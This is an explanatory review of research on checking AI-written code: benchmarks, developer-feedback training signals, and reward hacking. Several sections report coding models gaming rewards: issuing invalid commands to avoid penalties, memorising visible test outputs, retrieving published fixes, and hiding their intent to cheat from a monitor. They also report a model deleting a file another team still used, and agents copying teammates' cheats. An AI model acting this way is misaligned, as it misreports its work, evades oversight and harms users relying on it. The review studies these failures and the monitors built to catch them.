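The most direct evidence comes from *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), which gave six models detailed specifications of 165 applications and asked them to write both a program that meets each specification and a test suite that catches programs that don't. To grade the test suites, the researchers made an average of 74 faulty copies of each application, each violating one requirement. Claude Opus 5's programs passed 91.8% of the reference tests, but its test suites caught only 55.5% of the faulty copies. GPT-5.6 Sol's programs passed 86.9% of the tests,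 and its test suites caught 37.7% of the faulty copies.

Most of the tests the models wrote were valid, but there were too few of them, and they missed combinations of inputs. For example, one specification required a command to accept several file paths. Sol tested it with only one path, so its test suite missed a faulty copy of the application that ignored the second path. Giving the models a working copy of the application to experiment with did not improve their test suites.

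Egashira and colleagues show that models are bad at writing complete test suites, which is an important part of checking software but not all of it. They conclude that models can build software they cannot verify, but the two percentages measure different things. An application in the benchmark typically has 679 reference tests, so a program that passes 91.8% of them still fails about 56, and few customers would consider it finished. Writing tests from a specification is also harder than reviewing a repository, because a reviewer can read the code and test the parts that look doubtful.

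Qwen's results don't show that writing whole repositories has become easy. Its trained model scored below 25, and in later tests by Ding and colleagues, even the strongest model failed almost a third of the carefully checked tasks. Producing a repository that looks finished has become easy. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) makes a more modest claim that fits this evidence better: as code takes less effort to write, the bottleneck moves to human judgment about requirements and to realistic, often expensive evaluation. On this view, checking can become the larger part of the work without becoming harder.

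Leike's principle and Qwen's argument also concern different tasks. Leike's principle holds best when the task is to confirm a reported fault, but Qwen's evaluator has to establish that an application has no serious faults left. That may indeed be harder than writing the application, because the evaluator has to consider every way the program could fail, while the writer needs only one program that works.

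## Learning from the code that developers keep, correct or discard

Qwen's evaluator works only from a specification, whereas a developer who asks a coding model for a change knows what they wanted, knows the project and has to work with the result. Developers judge the code as part of their ordinary work, by merging it, rewriting part of it, asking for another attempt or throwing it away. A company that runs a coding assistant can record these reactions and train on them without paying anyone to grade the code.

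However, most of these reactions are missing or unclear. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, collected 38,241 conversations between users and OpenHands, an open platform for coding assistants, and trained a reviewer model on all but 386 of them, which they kept for testing. They could tell for only about 6% of the work whether developers had merged it, and for about 4% how much of the code developers had kept. Few users give ratings, and those who do may click by accident or rate the work before they discover its bugs.

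A developer's reaction also tends to come late, after the coding model has taken dozens of steps, and it doesn't identify the step that went wrong. Merges are especially hard to interpret because several conversations can contribute to one pull request, and a developer may undo the coding model's work or fix it by hand before merging. The merge then counts as a success for code the developer rejected or corrected.

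### Segments and code survival

Wang and colleagues first cut each conversation into segments. A segment starts with a user's message and ends when the coding model reports that it has finished. A problem in a benchmark such as SWE-bench usually produces one segment, while a real conversation may contain many.

They then measured how much of each segment's code was still there when developers merged the pull request:

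survival(s) = Σ lines_in_final(c) / Σ lines_total(c)

Both sums run over the commits c (saved sets of changes) that came from segment s. lines_total is the number of lines a commit added or modified, and lines_in_final is the number of those lines in the merged version. If a segment's commits added or modified 200 lines and developers kept 150 of them, its survival is 150 / 200, or 0.75.

Suppose the 200 lines add a way to export invoices. The user replies that the dates are wrong, and in a second segment the coding model replaces 50 of the lines with 30 new ones. Developers merge all 30, so the second segment has a survival of 1. A label based on merging would give both segments the same credit, even though the first contained the mistake.

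To calculate survival, Wang and colleagues use the output of the coding model's commands to identify which segment made each commit, and leave the segment unlabelled if the evidence is ambiguous. They match lines by file, type of change and text, so a line counts as lost if a developer moves it to another file or renames a variable in it. Survival can therefore fall even if the developer was happy with how the code worked.

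### Twenty-four features for the unlabelled segments

About 96% of the segments have no survival label. To learn something from them anyway, Wang and colleagues defined 24 features that a model can judge from the conversation alone:

| Group | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The coding model's behaviour | 13 | Misunderstood the request, skipped reasonable tests, repeated a failing action three or more times, added functions nobody asked for |
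| The user's reply | 9 | Corrected a detail, asked to undo the work, complained, overall sentiment |
| Infrastructure | 2 | An outage, or a fault that the coding model caused earlier |

OpenAI's o3 model marked which features applied to each segment, without seeing what later happened to the code. Wang and colleagues then trained a small reviewer model, based on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, to predict both the features and success. The reviewer can learn to recognise skipped tests or a misread request even from segments with no label showing whether developers kept the code. Both predictions use the same internal representation, so what the model learns from all 150,290 training segments can help it use the 4,266 that have survival labels. The reviewer scores a segment in about a second, compared with 17 seconds for o3.

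This helps only if the features are related to success. Wang and colleagues compared success rates with and without each feature. The table shows some of the differences in percentage points:

| Feature | SWE-bench | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete implementation | −21 | +1 |
| Insufficient testing | −21 | −1 |
| Misunderstood the request | −25 | −5 |
| Added functions nobody asked for | −2 | +4 |
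| User asked to remove or undo work | – | −13 |

In SWE-bench, skipped tests and unfinished work were associated with many more failures, but in real use they made almost no detectable difference. This may be because a later segment often completes the unfinished work, so developers keep the earlier code too, or because developers didn't notice the problem. Work with unrequested additions did slightly better than other work, a statistically significant difference.

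### How well the reviewer model predicted real outcomes

Wang and colleagues tested several versions of the reviewer model on held-out segments. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column of the table shows how often each version picked a correct solution from eight attempts at a SWE-bench problem.

| Training labels | AUC on real outcomes | Correct pick from eight |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark results only | 0.45 (survival), 0.48 (merging) | 45.6% |
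| Merging | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Merging and features | 0.58 | 72.1% |
| Survival | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Survival and features | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

The reviewer model trained only on benchmark attempts was no better than chance at predicting what developers would keep. SWE-RM also learned from benchmark-style test results, though from far more of them, and nobody seems to have tested how well it predicts what developers keep. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the tests, which gives some reason to expect a similar problem with SWE-RM.

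In its plain-language summary, *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026), OpenHands reports scores of 0.69 for survival and 0.58 for merging, and calls survival the stronger training signal. Without the features, however, the scores were almost the same, 0.65 and 0.64, and adding the features made the prediction of merging worse. The scores also come from different tests, because each version had to predict its own label. A better argument for survival is that it did at least as well with about half as many labelled segments.

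The AUC of 0.69 also depends on counting a segment as a success only if developers kept every line, so the segment with a survival of 0.75 would count as a failure. When Wang and colleagues trained a version that counted a survival of 0.5 or more as a success, the AUC fell to 0.54.

Even the best version predicts survival only weakly. Of the test segments it approved, 60% were successes, compared with about 54% of all test segments, a rate implied by the published precision and recall.

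### Choosing between attempts and stopping early

Using a reviewer model to choose among eight attempts per problem, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5, solved about 4.7 percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified than choosing at random. The gain came entirely from the 148 of 500 problems where some attempts succeeded and others failed, since selection can't change the result on the other 352. On those 148 problems, the reviewer model's pick was correct 73.8% of the time, against 57.9% for a random pick, a gain of 15.9 points.

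Part of that gain may come from the reviewer model distinguishing between the two coding models, Sonnet and Opus. When it chose among four attempts by a single coding model, it gained only 3.9 points over chance with Sonnet and 2.6 with Opus. If one coding model solved more of the 148 problems than the other, the reviewer model could raise the combined result just by scoring that model's style higher.

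The features made the reviewer model less dependent on which model wrote the code. A version trained on survival alone gained 7.0 points with Sonnet but fell 8.1 points below chance with Opus, probably because it had learned patterns that correlated with success in one model's code but not in the other's.

Wang and colleagues also tried early stopping. The coding model makes one attempt at a time, and the first attempt to score above 0.5 becomes the answer. On the same 148 problems, this gave results 17.7 points better than random selection and took 1.35 attempts on average, 83% fewer than making all eight.

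The 17.7-point gain is hard to reconcile with the other results. An average of 1.35 attempts means that the reviewer model accepted the first attempt on at least 65% of the problems. To produce the gain, about half of the remaining problems would have to change from failure to success, which is a lot to expect from a model whose AUC on SWE-bench attempts was 0.62. Versions of the reviewer model that were worse than chance at picking from eight attempts also gained almost 13 points from early stopping. The reduction in attempts is easier to interpret. OpenHands now offers early stopping in its command-line tool.

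### Training on the code that survived

Selection leaves the coding model unchanged. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained a coding model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, to imitate 3,673 segments chosen in one of three ways, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified:

| Segments used for training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 233 of 500 (46.6%) |
| Random | 231 (46.2%) |
| Highest scores from the reviewer model | 239 (47.8%) |
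| Developers kept every line | 252 (50.4%) |

Training the model to imitate random segments did not improve it. When it imitated segments selected by the reviewer model, it solved six more problems than the original model, which could easily be chance. Imitating segments that had survived gave a more convincing gain of 19 problems.

That gain may not come entirely from the developers' judgment. A segment gets a survival label only if it includes a commit, so every segment in the last group ended in saved code, while the random group would include conversations where the coding model only answered a question. Training on segments whose code developers later removed would have shown how much their judgment contributed.

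### Reading approval and rejection in a developer's reply

Developers reply to a coding model far more often than they leave a traceable commit. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team used these replies as labels. It collected 125,528 conversations between senior engineers at its company and a coding assistant. They contained 535,737 rounds, each made up of one user message and the assistant's complete response.

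A language model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, supplied the training signal by reading each developer reply and marking the assistant's preceding work as positive, negative or neutral. It relied on what the developer said about the work, so it didn't have to find the bugs itself. It had to quote words from the reply as evidence and choose neutral when in doubt.

Some replies, such as "do it" or "Start over", are clear, but others need interpretation. If a developer pastes in an error message that appeared after a change, the label is negative even though the developer hasn't criticised anything. If a developer adopts the assistant's workflow as a standing rule, the label is positive.

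After the opening requests, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Satisfied developers usually just ask for the next thing. The most common complaints were faulty execution (56.6%) and misunderstood requests (21.1%). The team counted about 79,000 clear and reasonable rejections in the data.

The team checked the labels against the outcomes of whole conversations. On average, 60.8% of rounds were negative in failed conversations, compared with 7.6% in successful ones. But the same model judged both the replies and the outcomes, so this doesn't show that a person would agree with either judgment.

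### Span-KTO, which learns from single pieces of work

The preference formula used in RLHF needs two versions of the same work, but a developer normally sees only one. The Qwen team therefore adapted KTO, a method that needs only a verdict on a single version. KTO is named after Kahneman and Tversky, two psychologists who argued that people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

Span-KTO applies this to one stretch of a conversation at a time. A stretch S is the text the coding model produced between two user messages, including its commands and edits. The method first calculates how much more likely the model has become to produce that text:

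r(S) = Σ [log π(yₜ) − log π_ref(yₜ)]

The sum runs over the tokens yₜ in the stretch. π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a token, and π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy from before the training gives to it. If r is above zero, the model has become more likely to write the stretch. The method compares r with z, a running average over recent stretches, and training then tries to lower this loss:

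- positive stretch: −λ₊ × σ(β(r − z))
- negative stretch: −λ₋ × σ(−β(r − z))
- neutral stretch: the ordinary imitation loss, the average of −log π(yₜ)

σ is the same sigmoid function as in the preference formula. β sets how strongly the model reacts to a verdict, and the two λ values set the weight of positive and negative verdicts.

Suppose β is 0.01, both λ values are 1, z is 20 and r is 70. Then β(r − z) is 0.5, so the loss is −0.62 if the developer approved the stretch and −0.38 if they rejected it. If r rose to 120, the loss would fall to −0.73 for an approved stretch and rise to −0.27 for a rejected one. Training lowers the loss, so it makes approved work more likely and rejected work less likely. The sigmoid flattens at both ends, so once a rejected stretch is very unlikely, it has little further effect on training.

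### Why throwing away rejected work did harm

It would be simpler to imitate the conversations and leave out the work that developers rejected. The Qwen team tried this by changing the weight of negative stretches in ordinary imitation training. The scores are averages over three SWE-bench benchmarks:

| Weight of negative stretches | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 (discarded) | 37.2% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
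| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 1 (same as neutral) | 41.8% |

(In the run with a weight of 0.8, the team also raised the weight of positive stretches slightly, to 1.2.)

Discarding rejected work lowered the score by 4.6 points. The team attributes this to the useful work that a rejected stretch still contains. One developer in the data complained, "I don't see the delete button on the page." The coding model might have found the right files, run the right commands and written most of the feature before leaving out that button. Developers probably also reject work on difficult tasks more often, so discarding rejected work would leave easier examples. The scores don't follow a smooth pattern, though. A weight of 0.5 did worse than 0, which suggests noisy results or an unstable method.

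Span-KTO works even though it pushes the model away from these same stretches, probably because useful routine steps also appear in neutral and positive stretches, where training makes them more likely. The net effect would then be mostly to discourage whatever is peculiar to rejected work. Raising λ₋, the weight on negative stretches, from 0.3 to its full value of 1 also increased the average score from 40.5% to 42.2%.

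With Span-KTO, the coding model solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% after ordinary imitation of the same conversations. On Aone-bench, an internal company benchmark, the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. Span-KTO also outscored ordinary imitation on the other three benchmarks, including by 7.8 points on SWE-bench Multilingual and 5.1 points on OctoBench, which tests instruction following, though reweighting did almost as well on OctoBench.

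These results compare ways of using the same data, and 54.2% is not the model's score before training. The team also chose β and the checkpoint by their results on the SWE-bench benchmarks. But the other two values of β it tried gave 57.6% and 56.4% on SWE-bench Verified, so the advantage over imitation doesn't depend on one value of β.

The gain on Aone-bench may be much larger because the engineers' replies taught the model what their company's projects require, which would be the main attraction of this kind of feedback, or because the benchmark resembles the training conversations. Outsiders can't tell, because the benchmark and the conversations are both private.

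The model's behavior also improved on problems it failed to solve, as scored by a reviewer model that read its trajectories. Its efficiency score rose by 34.5% and its communication score by 26.5%. A developer who has to take over a failed attempt would notice this improvement, even though tests of the final code would not measure it.

### Cursor's training on live users

The Qwen team trained on a fixed collection of old conversations. Cursor, which makes a programming editor, has gone further by training models on users' reactions while the models were in use. It began with Tab, which suggests the next edit as a person types. Cursor gets feedback within seconds, when the user accepts or ignores the suggestion.

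Cursor designed the reward so that Tab does best by showing a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. For example, a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing has this effect, because the expected reward for a suggestion with acceptance probability p is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), but Tab interrupted them less often with ones they didn't want.

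Composer, Cursor's model for larger tasks, learns mainly in simulated coding environments. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes an extra stage that uses real users, because a developer's computer is much easier to simulate than the developer.

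Cursor releases a version of Composer, collects billions of tokens of interactions with it, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs its own benchmarks to check that the new version hasn't become worse, and releases it. One cycle takes about five hours, which is short enough that the feedback concerns the current model's behaviour, or something very close to it. The signal is still noisy and needs large batches.

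In a comparison on live users, edits by the updated Composer 1.5 were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Jackson and colleagues don't give the reward formula, the number of users or how long an edit had to stay to count.

Cursor reports two ways in which Composer gained reward without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

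The second case shows how persistence can mislead. Suppose 80 of 100 edits are easy and 95% of them persist, while the other 20 are risky and half of them persist, so 86% persist overall. If the model asks a question instead of making the risky edits, persistence rises to 95%, although users get less done. Code survival as OpenHands defines it has a similar gap, because a segment without a traceable commit gets no label. This does little harm when developers only use the labels to choose training examples, but a coding model trained on live survival scores might learn to leave doubtful work uncommitted.

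Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people need the work done, and that each attempt amounts to a bug report. The argument works for behaviour that users notice, such as broken commands and endless questions, but they may not notice a missing security check for months.

Cursor has since moved to a model it trained with SpaceXAI. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* mentions trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of developers working with coding models, but describes no reward from live users. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product became Grok Build in November 2026.

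### What survival misses

A developer can remove only the bad code they find. Suppose one coding model writes 100 lines, 10 of them bad, and the developer reads everything and removes all 10. Survival, the share of lines kept, is 0.90. Another model writes 1,000 lines for the same task, 100 of them bad, and the developer reads a fifth of them and removes 20 bad lines. Survival is 0.98, but 80 bad lines remain. Code can score higher because the developer read less of it, so training on survival could favour long changes that people give up on reading. Bodkin and colleagues measured a decline in review comments, which makes this a practical concern.

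Like line counts, developers' replies don't always show whether they checked the code. When a developer moves on to the next request, the Qwen team's labels are neutral whether the developer checked the work or only glanced at it. Span-KTO then trains the model to imitate the neutral stretches, including any bugs the developer missed.

OpenHands also stops measuring at the merge, before most users run the code. Following the code for longer would reveal some of the later problems, but longer survival is hard to interpret. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests under 88 combinations of measurement choices. For models that work under human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, developers kept the code longer than human-written code in nearly every combination where there was a clear difference.

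Developers changed code by Devin, a coding model that works on its own, sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses when every line counted as independent evidence. This held in only 3 analyses after Rahman and colleagues accounted for the many lines that one commit often changes in the same repository. A reward based on lines also counts each line separately, even though a developer who removes a 500-line module may have made only one decision.

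Developers may keep, correct or discard code for reasons that have nothing to do with its quality. *Will It Survive?* (2026), which covers the same projects, found that a file's size and recent changes are better predictors of whether developers will modify a coding model's code than the code itself is. Developers may remove a good function from a frequently edited file when the product changes, or leave a poor one for years in a file they never edit.

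The reason for a change matters too. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Xia and Miller in which developers removed or changed model-written code at about the same rate as human code, but changed it to fix defects at a 49% higher rate. A score based only on whether code survives would rate the two kinds of code about equally. But when Rahman and colleagues applied the same study design to their own data, the result for defect fixes depended on how they classified the reasons for changes.

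Graders could closely examine a random sample of the code that developers keep, to estimate how much bad code survives unread. This would bring back some of the cost of paid grading, but only for the sample. Such checks will probably be needed more as tasks get longer. Jackson and colleagues expect users to check in only every few hours and to judge a complete result instead of single edits, which they expect to make feedback rarer but clearer. It will be clearer about whether the result seems to work, but a developer who returns to several hours of finished code has much more to read than one who watched each edit.

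## When coding models learn to satisfy the checker

Composer began making far fewer edits overall, which is how Cursor noticed that it was avoiding risky ones. A coding model can adapt to a test suite or a reviewer model in much the same way, but the change is harder to notice when the score keeps rising.

### How training wears out a checker

A checker is anything that scores a coding model's work during training. Developers can test a checker before training by comparing its scores with careful human judgments, but the result applies only to the kind of code the model was writing at the time. Training then shifts the model towards whatever the checker accepts, including code it accepts by mistake.

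Suppose that a coding model works honestly in 99% of its attempts and takes a shortcut in the other 1%. Honest attempts pass the checker half the time, and shortcuts pass 90% of the time. If each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to how often it passes, the shortcut gains on honest work by a factor of 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8, per round:

| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the shortcut | Attempts that pass | Attempts that pass honestly |
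|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 10% | 54% | 45% |
| 8 | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| 12 | 92% | 87% | 4% |

In real training the model also gets better at honest work, which can slow or prevent this process. But an early audit can mislead, because after four rounds in the example, nine in ten attempts are still honest and the pass rate has gone up.

The same thing can happen with a reviewer model. If it slightly overrates long programs or confident comments, the coding model learns to produce those as it would any other shortcut. A checker can also stop being useful without any cheating. Once every attempt passes, it can't distinguish between them, even if the code still has faults it doesn't check for.

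A fixed checker can work well if it comes close to measuring what people want. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing all of a puzzle's tests instead of two easy ones, the model misled human graders much less. *The Verification Horizon* therefore goes beyond the evidence in concluding that no fixed reward can stay effective as a coding model improves. Still, it is hard to build a checker that comes close to measuring what people want from a large application.

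### SpecBench, which hides the tests that combine features

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far visible tests can mislead when a coding model builds a whole program. Their benchmark has 30 tasks, ranging from a reader for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The coding model gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. A second set of tests stays hidden and combines those features as a user might. The specification already requires these combinations, so a correct program should pass both sets. The measure of reward hacking is

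gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

One task is to build a database. The visible tests check separately whether it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test might combine all three in one query. One program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. It handled each feature in a separate piece of code, and the grouping code couldn't find the columns that the joining code had added.

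Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open models, including versions of DeepSeek and Kimi, in about 2,000 runs. In each run, the coding model improved its program step by step, using the visible test results. All the models scored almost equally well on the visible tests. The stronger models did better on the hidden tests, but every model still scored lower on them than on the visible ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, this gap averaged between 43 and 48 points under each of three search procedures for choosing which version to improve next.

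The gap tended to be larger for longer programs. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference version. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. But length explains only about a fifth of the variation, so some short programs had large gaps and some long ones had small gaps.

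Length may not be the direct cause, either. The short tasks average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines, and the long tasks average 54 for 45,600 lines. Visible tests per thousand lines therefore fall from about ten to about one, and some of the increase in the gap could come from this thinner coverage. A team could avoid that by writing more tests as its project grows, although the number of possible feature combinations grows much faster than the number of features.

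### When search prefers the worse program

The clearest case of cheating came from the task of building a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. At one step, GPT-5.2-Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It also produced a 2,900-line program that had memorised the expected outputs of the visible tests, and which passed 97% of those tests but none of the hidden ones. The search procedure discarded the real compiler because it chose the version with the higher visible score.

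The coding model's weights did not change in these runs. Repeatedly choosing versions by their visible score was enough to favour a cheat, and more searching did not reliably help. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, models tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The visible score measured the speed of the small program alone, and the hidden score measured the speed of a full training job that used it. The gap between the success rates on the two scores grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

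Most of the failures in SpecBench were not deliberate, though, and "reward hacking" is not an accurate name for the whole gap. Tests that combine features are harder to pass even when the model isn't gaming them. If every feature of a program works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the program passes 95% of the single-feature tests but only about 81% of tests that combine four features, a gap of 14 points. Ordinary mistakes could account for many of the smaller gaps, but not for a 65-point gap in a program that passed every visible test.

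Zhao and colleagues also tried adding combined tests to the visible set. For the database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the coding model could fix the problem once the visible tests checked for it. The database has only 11 hidden tests, so this improvement amounts to about three tests. For the compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and for several other tasks it hardly changed. Better tests seem to help when the coding model is capable of the work but the earlier tests didn't require it.

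People who supervise a coding model can miss the same errors that its tests miss. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line compiler under human supervision, using a well-known collection of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of its hidden ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The compiler accepted them because its original tests contained only valid programs. Half of SpecBench's hidden compiler tests come from the same collection, so the 83.3% probably overstates how well the compiler works.

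### Qwen's judge of task quality

SpecBench's hidden tests can reveal a problem, but if developers used them as a reward, models would be trained to satisfy those tests too. The Qwen team instead tried to fix the training setup, starting with the tasks.

The team builds many of its training tasks automatically from pull requests on GitHub. For each task, it checks that the tests fail before the official fix and pass after it. A task can pass this check and still be unfair. *The Verification Horizon* describes instructions that refer to a private chat and tests that expect a spelling mistake from the original code. Honest work on such a task usually gets no reward, so training may be able to reward only shortcuts.

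The team therefore built a reviewer model that explores the repository, runs commands and reads the tests. It then judges whether the instruction is clear enough and whether the tests check what the instruction requires. On tasks that people had labelled, its precision and recall were mostly around 90% or higher for instruction clarity. Judging the tests was harder. Even with worked examples and the official fix, its precision was 75.9% and its recall 87.2%, so about a quarter of its positive answers were wrong.

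Bad tasks were much more common among those the coding model never solved. A developer who keeps such tasks because they look challenging may be collecting broken tests, which fits OpenAI's audit of the hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified. The Qwen team's coding model did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro when trained on the filtered tasks than without the filter, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified.

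### Watching how the coding model got its answer

Even when a task is fair, a coding model may be able to pass the tests by copying a published fix instead of working one out, because tests examine only the final code. The Qwen team had already removed later changes from each repository's history and cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. Its reviewers still found that the model had retrieved an existing solution in 4.32% of training attempts. Those attempts passed the tests 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall. Attempts in which the model interfered with the tests passed less often than average, presumably because the team had already removed most of the benefit of doing so.

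Like the shortcut in the earlier example, retrieval was rare but earned a higher reward than honest work. The team added a monitor that checks the whole trajectory, including commands, network use and edited files, for known kinds of shortcut. When it finds one, training lowers the reward for that attempt. As the coding model changes, a reviewer model periodically searches recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the team adds any that recur to the monitor's list.

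The team then compared coding models trained with and without the monitor. In the table, the share that passed the tests is the sum of the last two columns:

| Benchmark | Monitor in training | Passed the tests | Passed without a known shortcut | Passed with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | No | 77.8% | 36.5% | 41.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes | 65.7% | 65.0% | 0.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | No | 74.5% | 50.7% | 23.8% |
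| SWE-bench Multilingual | Yes | 67.2% | 66.3% | 0.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | No | 54.0% | 33.4% | 20.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Yes | 50.4% | 50.3% | 0.1% |

On average, solutions obtained by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and clean solutions rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. *The Verification Horizon* also credits the task-quality judge for these changes in its introduction, but only the monitor varied in this comparison.

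The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%. A developer who looked only at test results would have concluded that the monitor did harm, and would have kept the model that cheated.

The 0.56% figure could miss some shortcuts because the same monitor shaped the training and measured the result, and any shortcut it doesn't recognise counts as a clean solution. Training can also teach a model to hide its cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which developers penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing the intention. Qwen's monitor checks actions, which are harder to disguise than reasoning, but Vaid also cites work in which penalties on actions led to concealment.

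The fall in the total pass rate is some evidence against concealment, because the total should have stayed near 69% if the coding model had only learned to hide its shortcuts. Checking a sample with a reviewer that wasn't used in training would give better evidence. OpenAI can make that kind of comparison because it keeps its training checks separate from the reviewer it gives developers.

### Web pages that a reviewer model reads or uses

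To judge the part of an application that runs in a web browser, the Qwen team first used a reviewer model that read the source code and looked at fixed screenshots. Its checklist averaged 25.9 items per task, covering areas such as functions, content and layout. When the reviewer ranked eight coding models by their results on 671 tasks, its ranking was close to the one people gave (a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.91). But it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Ties may explain part of the disagreement, but averaging over hundreds of tasks can still hide many wrong verdicts, which matters because training uses the individual scores.

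When the team trained a coding model against reviewers of this kind, the model learned to write longer and longer styling and script code, which raised its scores. A reviewer that can't use the page has to infer from the code whether a feature works. Suppose a shop page has 40 lines of code for adding an item to the basket, but the code refers to a button that doesn't exist. The code looks like a finished feature, and the screenshot shows a normal page. Adding more code like this makes the page appear to have more features, which the reviewer can then credit.

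The team's interactive reviewer operates the page. One model reads a description of the page and plans a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A program carries them out in a real browser and records the screen, and another model scores the recording against the checklist. On the shop page, the recording would show that nothing reaches the basket. Extra code that has no effect on the page adds nothing to the recording, so it does little to raise the score. With this reviewer, the length of the coding model's output stayed stable, and the model reached higher test scores than with the other two reviewers the team tried.

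The scoring model receives the page's source code as well as the recording, although *The Verification Horizon* says the interactive reward comes from the page's behaviour and not from source code. The recording therefore limits the old weakness but doesn't remove it. The plan may be another weak point, because the planning model writes all of it before the first click. This takes less compute and avoids a chain of errors, but the model can't investigate anything odd that appears later. A coding model might eventually learn to finish only the buttons that the plan usually includes.

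The team also used the interactive reviewer to pick the best of four attempts, then trained a coding model to imitate the chosen attempts. The model's score on an internal human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. The team did not compare this with training on randomly chosen attempts, which had produced most of the gain in Qwen's experiment with whole repositories, so it is unclear how much the reviewer contributed.

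### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, includes a reward-hacking test of 20 models. The test measures how often each one cheats on ordinary tasks, as an average over 25 scenarios. The table combines rates from the tracker with others from a news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

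| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | InternetUA |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | InternetUA |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | InternetUA |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | InternetUA |

The range suggests that frequent cheating is avoidable, although the tracker doesn't show what the developers did differently in training. Cheating here includes more than fooling a test. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a model that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using. Each variant of a scenario ran only five times, so small differences, such as the one between the two GPT-6.2 models, may be due to chance.

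How often a model cheats also depends on what it sees other models get away with. Vaid, at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each a copy of one of six leading models. The agents worked on programming problems that each included one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests, and an honest agent could report the fault or submit code that failed.

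When GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could read a file showing what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single sentence in the instructions could also have a large effect. When told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and were not told this.

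A reviewer model approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but this did not solve the problem. Of the 172 agents that saw the cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 went on to cheat. They could still see in the rejected code how to pass a test that could not be passed without cheating. Teams that use a reviewer model may need to hide rejected work from other agents. Warnings from honest agents helped more. After one agent cheated, 61 of 80 others cheated if nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after a second.

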